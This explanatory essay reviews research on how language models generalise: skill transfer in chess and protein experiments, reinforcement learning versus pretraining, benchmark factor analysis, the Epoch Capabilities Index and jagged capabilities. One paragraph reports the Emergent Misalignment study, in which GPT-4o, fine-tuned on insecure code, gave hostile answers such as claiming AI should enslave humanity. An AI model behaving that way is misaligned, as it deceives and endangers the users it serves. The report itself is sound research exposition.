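Liu and colleagues showed that a standard network can learn Newton's description, but they made it easier to find. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and Chollet would count that knowledge as a prior. Every star in their data also had the same mass, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment, and a network cannot infer them from two positions.

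Learning to predict a sequence can still help a network with other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which player had more discs on an Othello board, a task that isn't part of ordinary play. A network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that started from scratch. Other networks, trained further to reconstruct the whole board, often got some squares wrong while still getting every legal move right, so they had kept the information needed for prediction but lost some of the rest.

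### Errors that follow the probability of text

If prediction shapes what a network learns, it should also shape its mistakes. McCoy and colleagues expected language models to fail more often when the right answer is an improbable string of words, and they looked for such errors in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. "Map" becomes "znc" and "mat" becomes "zng". Suppose a coded sentence reads "The cat sat on the map". A decoder that applies the rule exactly will write "map". A predictor in effect multiplies two quantities:

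p(answer | code) ∝ p(code | answer) × p(answer)

To take invented numbers, if the coded letters favour "map" by 20 to 1, but "mat" is 100 times more likely to end such a sentence, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "mat". The models of 2023 made errors of this kind, decoding likely sentences much more accurately than unlikely ones, although the cipher is equally easy in both cases.

The models could often decode the cipher, so they were doing more than producing likely sentences. McCoy and colleagues think it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can do this at all. The errors suggest that such models combine a partly learned rule with estimates of which text is likely, and rely more on those estimates where the rule is weak.

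These results predate models trained to reason at length. Working through a code letter by letter turns one difficult prediction into many easy ones, which should reduce a model's bias toward likely sentences. It might not eliminate that bias, because each step is still a prediction.

### Skills missing from the training data

A skill that is rare in the data may depend heavily on what the model learns from everything else. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this by withholding skills. Most of their experiments used small language models trained to predict the moves of online chess games. When a player's king is in check (under attack), the only legal moves are to move the king, capture the attacker or block its path.

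In one experiment, researchers trained models only on chess games in which no check occurs, about 9% of the total. They then showed the models the first check from each of about 1,700 new games.

| Measure | Trained on games without checks | Trained on all games |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked legal reply was the one actually played | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Total probability given to legal moves | 45–52% | 85–91% |
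| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a matched pair | 65–78% | 93–97% |

Choosing a legal reply at random would have matched the move played 29% of the time, and always choosing the most common move about 40%. The models could therefore choose between legal replies almost as well as fully trained models, presumably because a good move in check resembles a good move elsewhere. But they gave about half of their probability to illegal moves, so they had not learned that a player must respond to a check.

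The matched pairs in the last row show that the models had learned part of the rule. Each pair tested the same two moves on two boards, with only one move legal on the first board and only the other legal on the second. A model that ignored the position would never prefer the legal move on both. The models probably learned this from related rules. Even in games without checks, a king may not move onto an attacked square, and a piece that shields the king may not move out of the way. When Marosi and Antal trained other models without examples of such rules, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Withholding random positions reduced it by 19% or 33%, roughly in line with the number removed.

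The knowledge was also patchy. Marosi and Antal gave the smallest of the models trained without checks 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which no piece can block because knights jump. Its probability of making a legal move rose from 57% to 90% at new knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after training on the same number of ordinary moves. Training on blocks raised that probability to 89% but did not improve replies to knight checks. A person who understood why a check must be answered would probably have applied what they learned from one kind of check to the other. Each result comes from a single training run, and only 92 positions required a block.

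### The cost of restoring a skill

A different set of models read games that did contain checks, but training skipped their predictions of the replies. This let Marosi and Antal vary the share f of replies that counted. For chess, they found that

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) are the odds of a legal reply from a model trained on all the replies, and odds(0) the odds from one trained on none. Both models must be equally good at predicting everything else. If the fully trained model's odds are 20 to 1 and the other's are even, keeping 10% of the replies gives 2.9 to 1. The probability of a legal reply is then 74%, compared with 95% and 50%. The formula predicted the behaviour of small chess models to within about one percentage point. It also worked for country capitals in a language model with 7 billion weights, but for several other skills it was accurate only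 after the researchers fitted extra parameters to the data.

They then restored the missing replies to the training data of models that had never trained on them. Starting from the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, the chess models needed 0.10% to 0.78% of the data that a new model would have needed to reach the same level. Counting the data from a short preparatory stage, which contained none of the missing replies, raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%.

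Marosi and Antal tested whether a well-trained network learns anything faster. They invented a rule of equal difficulty by scrambling the names of the correct moves in a fixed way. New models learned the real and scrambled rules at almost the same speed, but models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Most of their advantage was therefore specific to the real rule, which they had partly learned from the rest of the game.

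Restoring the replies mainly taught the models when to apply what they had learned. In one of the larger chess models, training on less than 1% of the usual data moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check, while the model's ranking of the legal replies did not change. A model of chemical structures written as text changed even faster. The probability it gave to the digit that closes a ring of atoms rose from 0.0004 to 0.36 within two training steps after those digits returned. A model can therefore score near zero on a test of a skill it has almost completely learned.

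The pattern held for ordinary text. Marosi and Antal let the model with 7 billion weights read the names of capitals during training but did not train it to predict them. Starting from its last checkpoint, the model then needed 1% to 2% of the usual data to reach the chosen level, and it needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled assignment of capitals to countries as to learn the true one. From the two checkpoints before the last, it needed 11% to 22% of the usual data, and from the three earliest it did not reach that level. They also removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of another model of that size. Once they restored the documents, the model recovered half of the lost accuracy with about 2% of the training data that a model trained on unfiltered data had needed.

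These findings complicate the breadth view's claim that each ability depends on its share of the examples. Related material can replace most of a skill's own examples, and does so more effectively as the model improves. But that material came from the same game or the same body of text, and even within chess, examples of one kind of reply did not replace examples of another.

The results also matter to developers who filter dangerous material out of training data to prevent misuse. Filtering delays an ability, but more advanced models need less data to acquire it. Filtering still worked better than removing a skill after the model had learned it. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire the skill as models that had learned and then lost it.

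## Experiments on transfer from one domain to another

Marosi and Antal's chess models filled gaps in one skill with what they had learned from the rest of the game. Far transfer, from one field to another, is a harder test. Psychologists studied it in people long before anyone tested language models for it, and found that a careless experiment can easily suggest transfer where there is little or none.

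### Chess and music lessons

Many schools teach chess partly in the hope that it will improve pupils' mathematics. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of earlier experiments. On average, children who had chess lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on academic and cognitive tests than children who did not, so the average chess pupil would do better than about 63% of children without lessons.

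Most of these experiments compared the chess pupils with children who had only ordinary lessons. The difference between such groups reflects the chess itself, the novelty of the lessons, the teacher's enthusiasm and the children's expectation of improving. An active control group takes up a different new activity, so novelty, enthusiasm and expectation affect it too. In *Does Chess Instruction Improve Mathematical Problem-Solving Ability?* (2017), Sala and Gobet taught chess to one group of primary-school children for 25 hours and checkers to another, while a third group did neither. The three groups, 233 children in total, did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving.

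Music lessons follow the same pattern. Sala and Gobet's *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) covers 54 studies. Children who took music lessons had an advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations in studies with neither random assignment nor active controls. Once Sala and Gobet allowed for design quality, the average effect was close to zero.

People already have a general ability to learn when they take up chess, and practice seems to add mostly knowledge of chess. A lack of far transfer therefore shows only that practising one demanding task does little to increase general ability, not that the learner lacks it.

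The school experiments started with learners who already had general ability. Experiments that give a language model extra training in a narrow field do too, so neither kind can show whether narrow training creates that ability. To test this, researchers have to start with a network whose weights are random.

### Training on patterns before text

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules soon produce a blank or repeating pattern, and others produce something close to noise. A few, such as Rule 110, produce intricate patterns between these extremes.

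In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small network to predict the behaviour of each rule. They then froze its inner weights and trained only new input and output layers for three other tasks. Two were puzzles about changing shapes, modelled on Chollet's ARC, and the third was predicting the moves of strong chess players. Networks trained on more complex rules generally needed less training to solve the puzzles and predicted chess moves more accurately. Several of the most chaotic rules were poor preparation for the harder puzzles and for chess, so the best training data had patterns that were complicated but still learnable.

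Predicting an automaton's next row requires only the current row, yet networks trained on complex rules also attended to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this use of history made the networks reusable, and conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity". Their results support a much weaker claim. With enough training, the networks generally solved the puzzles almost perfectly whatever rule they had started with, so the choice of rule mainly affected how quickly they learned. And for chess, the new layers still had to learn from chess games.

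Later experiments trained models briefly on generated patterns before ordinary pretraining. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each with ten possible states, and a small random neural network as the rule for updating the cells. Each sequence had its own rule, so a model could predict the later grids only by working out the rule from the earlier ones, which is a form of in-context learning.

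Lee and colleagues first trained the models on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on text, code or mathematics as usual. In models with 1.6 and 3 billion weights, this warm-up reduced perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, by 4% to 6%. A 6% reduction is about 0.09 bits per token. The models also reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. A warm-up on text was less effective, even with ten times as many tokens. The benefit for reasoning was small. On a test of school mathematics, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

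Different patterns help with different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences such as correctly nested brackets. This raised their accuracy at retrieving one item from a list of 30 pairs from 10% to 98%, while training on Rule 110 was better preparation for a form of addition. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in each sequence. Larger models that first trained on such sequences, in amounts equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, reached the usual loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

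Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, identified the useful structure more precisely. Their warm-up used a stack, a list that lets you remove only the newest item. If a program adds A and B, removes an item and then adds C, the stack contains A and C. The same steps on a queue, which removes the oldest item, leave B and C. The models had to predict what remained after many such steps.

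After normal pretraining on text and further training on question answering, small models that had first trained on stack data were better at questions that link several facts. For example, to answer where the director of a certain film was born, one must first identify the director. Scores on these questions rose by up to 3.9 points out of 100, but the models did not improve consistently on questions that compare separate facts. Models that had started with queues did worse than models with no warm-up, although their loss on text was similar. Stack data helped much less when the researchers mixed it into the text, and not at all when it came after the text.

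These experiments show that training on narrow data without any human language can give a network something reusable, which counts against the strictest version of the breadth view, in which a model learns only the tasks its data contain. But the two domains are probably more alike than they look, since tracking a stack and answering a question about a film director both require holding an intermediate result and returning to it. Text also made up about 99% or more of the training, and a model trained only on stacks could not read the question. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pretraining on generated data and add language afterwards from a small, curated collection, which would be a much stronger test.

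### Protein questions and general reasoning

AlphaFold's training transferred only to other questions about molecules. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, so researchers can test whether learning about proteins changes its other abilities. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, using a method they call Fold2Reason.

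The researchers took 1,000 proteins, each between 29 and 199 residues long. For each protein, a program used the measured coordinates to compute the answers to 12 questions, such as whether two particular residues touch. The researchers left the 9 billion weights of the model, Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged and trained about 43 million additional ones. The model had to answer the questions and also produce internal numbers from which a fixed decoder could reconstruct the protein's shape. The later tests did not use the decoder or the other protein-specific parts, so any improvement had to come from the adapted language model.

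The tests were ten benchmarks with 76,725 questions about spatial puzzles, videos of rooms, connections in graphs, chemistry, laboratory work and other kinds of reasoning. The average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Three separately trained copies improved by 3.12, 3.19 and 3.40 percentage points. Average scores rose on all ten benchmarks, by between 0.64 points (laboratory work) and 6.83 points (the harder graph problems).

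Fold2Reason's control experiments serve a similar purpose to the checkers lessons. In these experiments, the model got the same amount of practice answering questions, but with answers that did not describe the protein.

| Training | Change in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Questions and reconstruction of the shape (Fold2Reason) | +3.23 |
| Questions only, in the same simpler set-up as the controls | +3.22 |
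| Reconstruction only | +0.68 |
| Control: answers calculated from a random arrangement of points | +0.92 |
| Control: answers supplied for the model to copy | −0.09 |
| Control: answers taken from other examples | −0.27 |

Practice with the answer format cannot explain most of the gain, and real structures helped more than random ones. The results on individual benchmarks are less clear, since two of the three controls improved more than Fold2Reason on laboratory work, and two did on scientific problem-solving.

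The model learned little about proteins. Nine of the questions have two possible answers, two have three and one has 32, so guessing would be right about 43% of the time. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of training proteins, accuracy on unfamiliar proteins reached 54.6% with 2,000. With 4,000, accuracy became unstable and averaged 41.8%, no better than guessing. Yet the model's average score on the general benchmarks was still 3.02 points higher than the original model's. The predicted shapes were also poor, with an average TM-score of 0.17, far below the 0.5 that usually indicates a matching fold. The improvement on the general benchmarks is therefore unlikely to have come from understanding protein folding.

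The effect also depended on the model. Training on the questions alone raised the average by 5.41 points in a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, 4.84 in one with 4 billion and 3.22 in one with 9 billion. InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, gained 1.53 points, and Gemma-4-12B gained only 0.07. If protein questions taught a new and general reasoning skill, Gemma should have benefited too. The pattern is easier to explain if the training corrected some weakness that the Qwen models had and Gemma did not. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the model learned to reason better, used its existing abilities more reliably or adapted to the answer format.

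### Language models at the chessboard

Chess is a demanding test for language models because their training data includes a great deal of writing about it, but they are rarely trained specifically to play it. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like an average amateur. Some did worse than a program that picked legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to give a legal move in the right format. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, solved 55.6% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia. No other language model solved more than 15%.

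General models have improved a great deal since then. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated a rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale tied to the ratings of the website Lichess. Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 there. The usual formula for the share of points a player should win is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

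where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore expect to score about 94% against Maia. Each estimate comes from only 32 games, so these figures are approximate. Both models are still well below the median grandmaster, at 2730, and further below specialised engines. The ratings also don't show how much of the improvement came from better general reasoning and how much from additional chess in the training data.

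ChessArena also tested whether training on chess could improve a model's other abilities. Qwen3-8B was trained first on conversations about chess and selected games from the arena, including the players' written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Stockfish's evaluation of each move. In games where the model was given a list of legal moves, training raised its arena rating from 1335, below the random player's, to 1776.

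The model's score on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people to houses from a list of clues, rose from 25.9 to 48. The gain was most striking on medium-sized puzzles, from 12.1 to 55.4, but the model still solved almost none of the largest ones. Scores also rose on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on one programming test. Learning from written chess examples may have made the model worse on two other programming tests.

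The improvement may not have come from chess itself. Models that learned from the written chess examples and then had reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with no further chess, also improved on ZebraLogic. Liu and colleagues compared individual answers and found that the chess-trained model worked in more steps and checked its solution at the end. They ran the tests with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode switched off, so the training may have restored a way of working that the model already had. The study had no equivalent of the checkers lessons, such as written reasoning of similar length about a subject that involves no strategy.

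Queen, the strongest chess-playing language model, gained its skill differently. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built it by joining a small general language model to a network from the chess engine Leela, with new connections that let the language model read Leela's internal numbers while it writes. They first trained Queen on questions about a position, such as which pieces could give check, while keeping both original networks fixed. Queen then learned how to explain moves by training on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved over seven rounds. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its most promising moves, a second language model combined these analyses into one explanation, and Queen trained on the explanations that passed verification by the chess engine Stockfish.

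Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over these rounds. To see what Leela contributed, the researchers trained an early version without it, which received the position as a written list of pieces. This version scored 514, the rating the method assigns to a player that loses all 32 games, while the same version with Leela scored 1782. The language model could therefore hardly play without the engine's network. A version that had Leela but skipped the questions about positions also scored 514, because it had not learned to read the network's internal numbers.

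Queen is therefore a general language model with a specialist chess network inside it. It did not learn chess from its knowledge of language, and it plays worse than Leela's network alone. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how accurately the explanations used chess ideas, and gave Queen's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61, although it is a weaker player than Queen. All the evaluations concern chess, so they do not test whether borrowing an engine's knowledge improved the language model at anything else.

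### What carries over between tasks

An experiment on one pair of tasks can mislead if the pair happens to be favourable. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured many pairs. The researchers built 179 tasks that require a model to work from images, and trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning on one category at a time. They tested it on tasks it had not practised from all six categories. The table shows the change in score, out of 100.

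| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

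"Cognition" covers tasks such as mentally rotating objects and completing visual patterns. Meng and colleagues add up the gains in each row and find the largest total for cognition (33.1) and the smallest for geometry (17.1). They suggest that cognition tasks exercise varied skills, while many geometry tasks only require reading a quantity off a picture. Training on geometry also made the model worse at puzzles and algorithms, perhaps because it learned to answer immediately when it needed to work in steps.

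The totals include improvement in the category the model trained on. Excluding it leaves geometry last, with 10.5, but puts algorithms first, with 27.8, and lowers cognition to 16.4. Every kind of training improved logic by 5.8 to 9.9 points, and training on puzzles improved it slightly more than training on logic did. Training on algorithms improved cognition by 15.5 points but algorithms by only 0.9. If transfer depended mainly on shared content, each category should benefit most from its own training. Much of the gain probably came from something common to all the tasks, such as following instructions or reasoning for longer before answering.

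Transfer between four video games was more limited. After practice at FrozenLake, in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, the model's score on that game rose from 0.3 to 97.7. Practice at any of the other three games also raised the FrozenLake score by 25.7 to 45 points, presumably because FrozenLake is simple. Most other transfers added less than 10 points, and FrozenLake practice lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048. The model also relied on its understanding of language. It barely improved at Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, when the researchers left the rules out of the instructions.

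Mathematics is the most important practical case because developers have trained models on it so heavily. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. The model often lost general abilities when it learned by imitating written solutions, but its improvement carried over to other kinds of task when it was rewarded for its own correct answers.

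Reinforcement learning probably transfers better than imitation partly because it disturbs a model's existing general abilities less. It selects among answers the model already gives, while imitation pulls the model towards someone else's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. In ChessArena, the improvements outside chess came mainly from the reinforcement learning stage.

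Transfer may not require automatic checks. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build interactive web applications, with rewards from a language model that compared each result with written requirements. The trained model's pass rate on their main benchmark rose by 14.4 percentage points, and they also report gains on tasks unlike those in training.

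### Creating ability or drawing it out

If reinforcement learning selects among answers a model can already give, it may not create any ability at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave each many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

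pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, the trained models did better. With many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90%, but the model stops using the approach that occasionally solved the second problem, so that rate falls to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the model can now solve a narrower range of problems. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

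One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained models kept an advantage over the base models even with many attempts.

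Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. It then solved some problems that the original model could not solve even after many attempts. It tended to improve most where the original model had been weakest. These results support the larger role that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* gives to reinforcement learning.

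The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a solution needs five steps and a model gets each right 20% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it will complete the solution about a third of the time. The model could already do each step, but now it can solve a problem it almost never solved before, and further training can reward longer solutions. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Either way, the model needed the steps before the rewards could have any effect, and it learned them in pretraining.

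Narrow training can also change a model's behavior far outside the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain it. The model seems to have become more like an assistant that would deceive a user. It could do this only because pretraining had already taught it how such characters behave in other situations, whereas a network trained from scratch on the same 6,000 examples would have had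 no behavior outside programming to change.

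## One general ability or many uneven ones

If skills carried over freely between domains, a model that improved at one would improve at the rest. Benchmark scores suggest something like this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same language models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, had a median correlation of 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. Yet the top-ranked models still fail at tasks that most people find easy. The correlations don't rule this out, because they compare models with one another rather than with people.

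### Looking for a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he invented factor analysis to study the pattern. The method looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many scores. With a single factor,

score of model i on test j = average for test j + loadingⱼ × factorᵢ + remainder

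where the loading expresses how strongly a test depends on the factor. The table gives invented scores for four models.

| Model | Mathematics | Software | Average of the two | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 | +5 |

The last two columns contain the same information as the two before them, since each mathematics score is the average plus half the difference, and each software score is the average minus half the difference. But the averages range from 20 to 80, while half the difference is never more than 5 points from zero. The variance is 500 for the averages and 25 for the half-differences, so the averages account for 500/525, or about 95%, of the variation. A model's average therefore describes its two scores well, and the difference shows whether it is better at mathematics or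 software.

With dozens of benchmarks, a computer has to find the best weights for combining the scores. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

### One large component and a small one

Ruan and colleagues applied this method to roughly 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the largest looked like general capability. Within a family of similar models, the components rose steadily with the computing power used in training.

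Other early studies disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 one group found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a larger collection of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark, from graduate-level science questions to programming, had a positive weight in it. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as "Claude". Anthropic made the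 five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

Tests borrowed from psychology give a similar result. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 tasks from research on memory, attention, social reasoning and self-assessment. The scores shared two dimensions, the first closely tied to model size. The researchers also sorted the tasks into five groups by the mental ability each was designed to study. A model's scores on the other tasks in a group predicted its score on a given task no better than its scores on a random group of tasks of the same size. The models therefore have abilities that apply across tasks, but these do not match the categories psychologists devised for people.

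### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the common component into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats benchmarks much as a chess website treats its puzzles, which have difficulty ratings on the same scale as the players, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and a model with capability C should score

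expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 12% on it, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

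In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee breaks the scores down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but its 164 in software was below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI calculates these scores by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, as described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Astra therefore did as well in mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

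Astra's scores in the two fields differ by six points. That is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1, but much less than the 16 points that separate it from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Over a year or more, models have improved in both fields by more than their scores differ between the two.

The index cannot show a weakness that all models share, because it measures difficulty by how models perform. Suppose a set of puzzles any ten-year-old could solve and a set of graduate physics questions both have a difficulty of 150. A model at 150 would be expected to get half the answers right on each. The index would record this as an even performance, although a person who could answer half the physics questions would probably solve almost all the puzzles.

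### Why scores rise together

Later language models usually have more computing power and data behind them, so they do better on almost any test. This makes scores on different tests correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 12 because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that this effect inflates its correlations, particularly for benchmarks with results from many years. One such benchmark covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly every test.

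The invented table shows why a large common factor need not mean a single ability. Suppose one company released models A to D a year apart, and each year it bought more mathematics problems and more programming exercises. The scores could match the table exactly even if practice at mathematics never helped with programming.

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, and benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers can afford to supply them.

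The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on models that work as agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is small, and in the transfer experiments, training on one category of task often improved others by very unequal amounts, which suggests a position between the two extremes.

A common factor also doesn't favor the objective view over the breadth view, since under both, abilities should rise together when developers train better predictors on more data of every kind. Cases where a model does well at some tasks and poorly at others are more informative.

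### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on an experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better answers than those without it. On another task, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. GPT-4's unevenness did harm here because the consultants could not tell which kind of task they had been given.

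In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe language models. The best models could solve complex mathematical problems, yet some answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger.

Researchers have since measured this jaggedness in several ways. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a range of human cognitive abilities, and its scores ran from zero to full marks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that this length was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and reasoning tasks.

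Hou and colleagues provide some of the clearest direct comparisons between models and people. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they correctly repeated three digits backwards only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The models could still see the digits while answering, so the first result is weak evidence about memory. The second result is more surprising because the models only had to copy three visible digits in reverse.

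### Naming colours

The Stroop test measures how well someone can suppress an automatic response. The person sees colour words in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. People slow down but remain accurate, even on long lists.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the test to language models that accept images. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. In one trial it recognised the Stroop test without being told what the image was for, and still got three of the ten colours wrong.

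Long lists were only part of the difficulty. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, models remained nearly perfect at reading the words and excellent at naming colours when the word and the ink matched, but failed when the two conflicted. Hou and colleagues found the same weakness without images, using written labels in place of ink. Conflict lowered the average accuracy of the models they tested from 93% to 56%, and that of people from 98% to 93%. In 38% of the conflicting trials, the models answered with the word they were supposed to ignore.

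The results are not strong enough to support the conclusion by Patel and his co-authors that the attention mechanism in language models is fundamentally limited. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 showed similar declines, but the researchers tested these newer models on a smaller sample in September 2025. Allan (2026) also reports, in *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, that GPT-5 in thinking mode could write a program that did the task flawlessly. The wording of the question matters too. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes tests that asked "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. A more specific question changed the size of the effect in one model but did not remove it.

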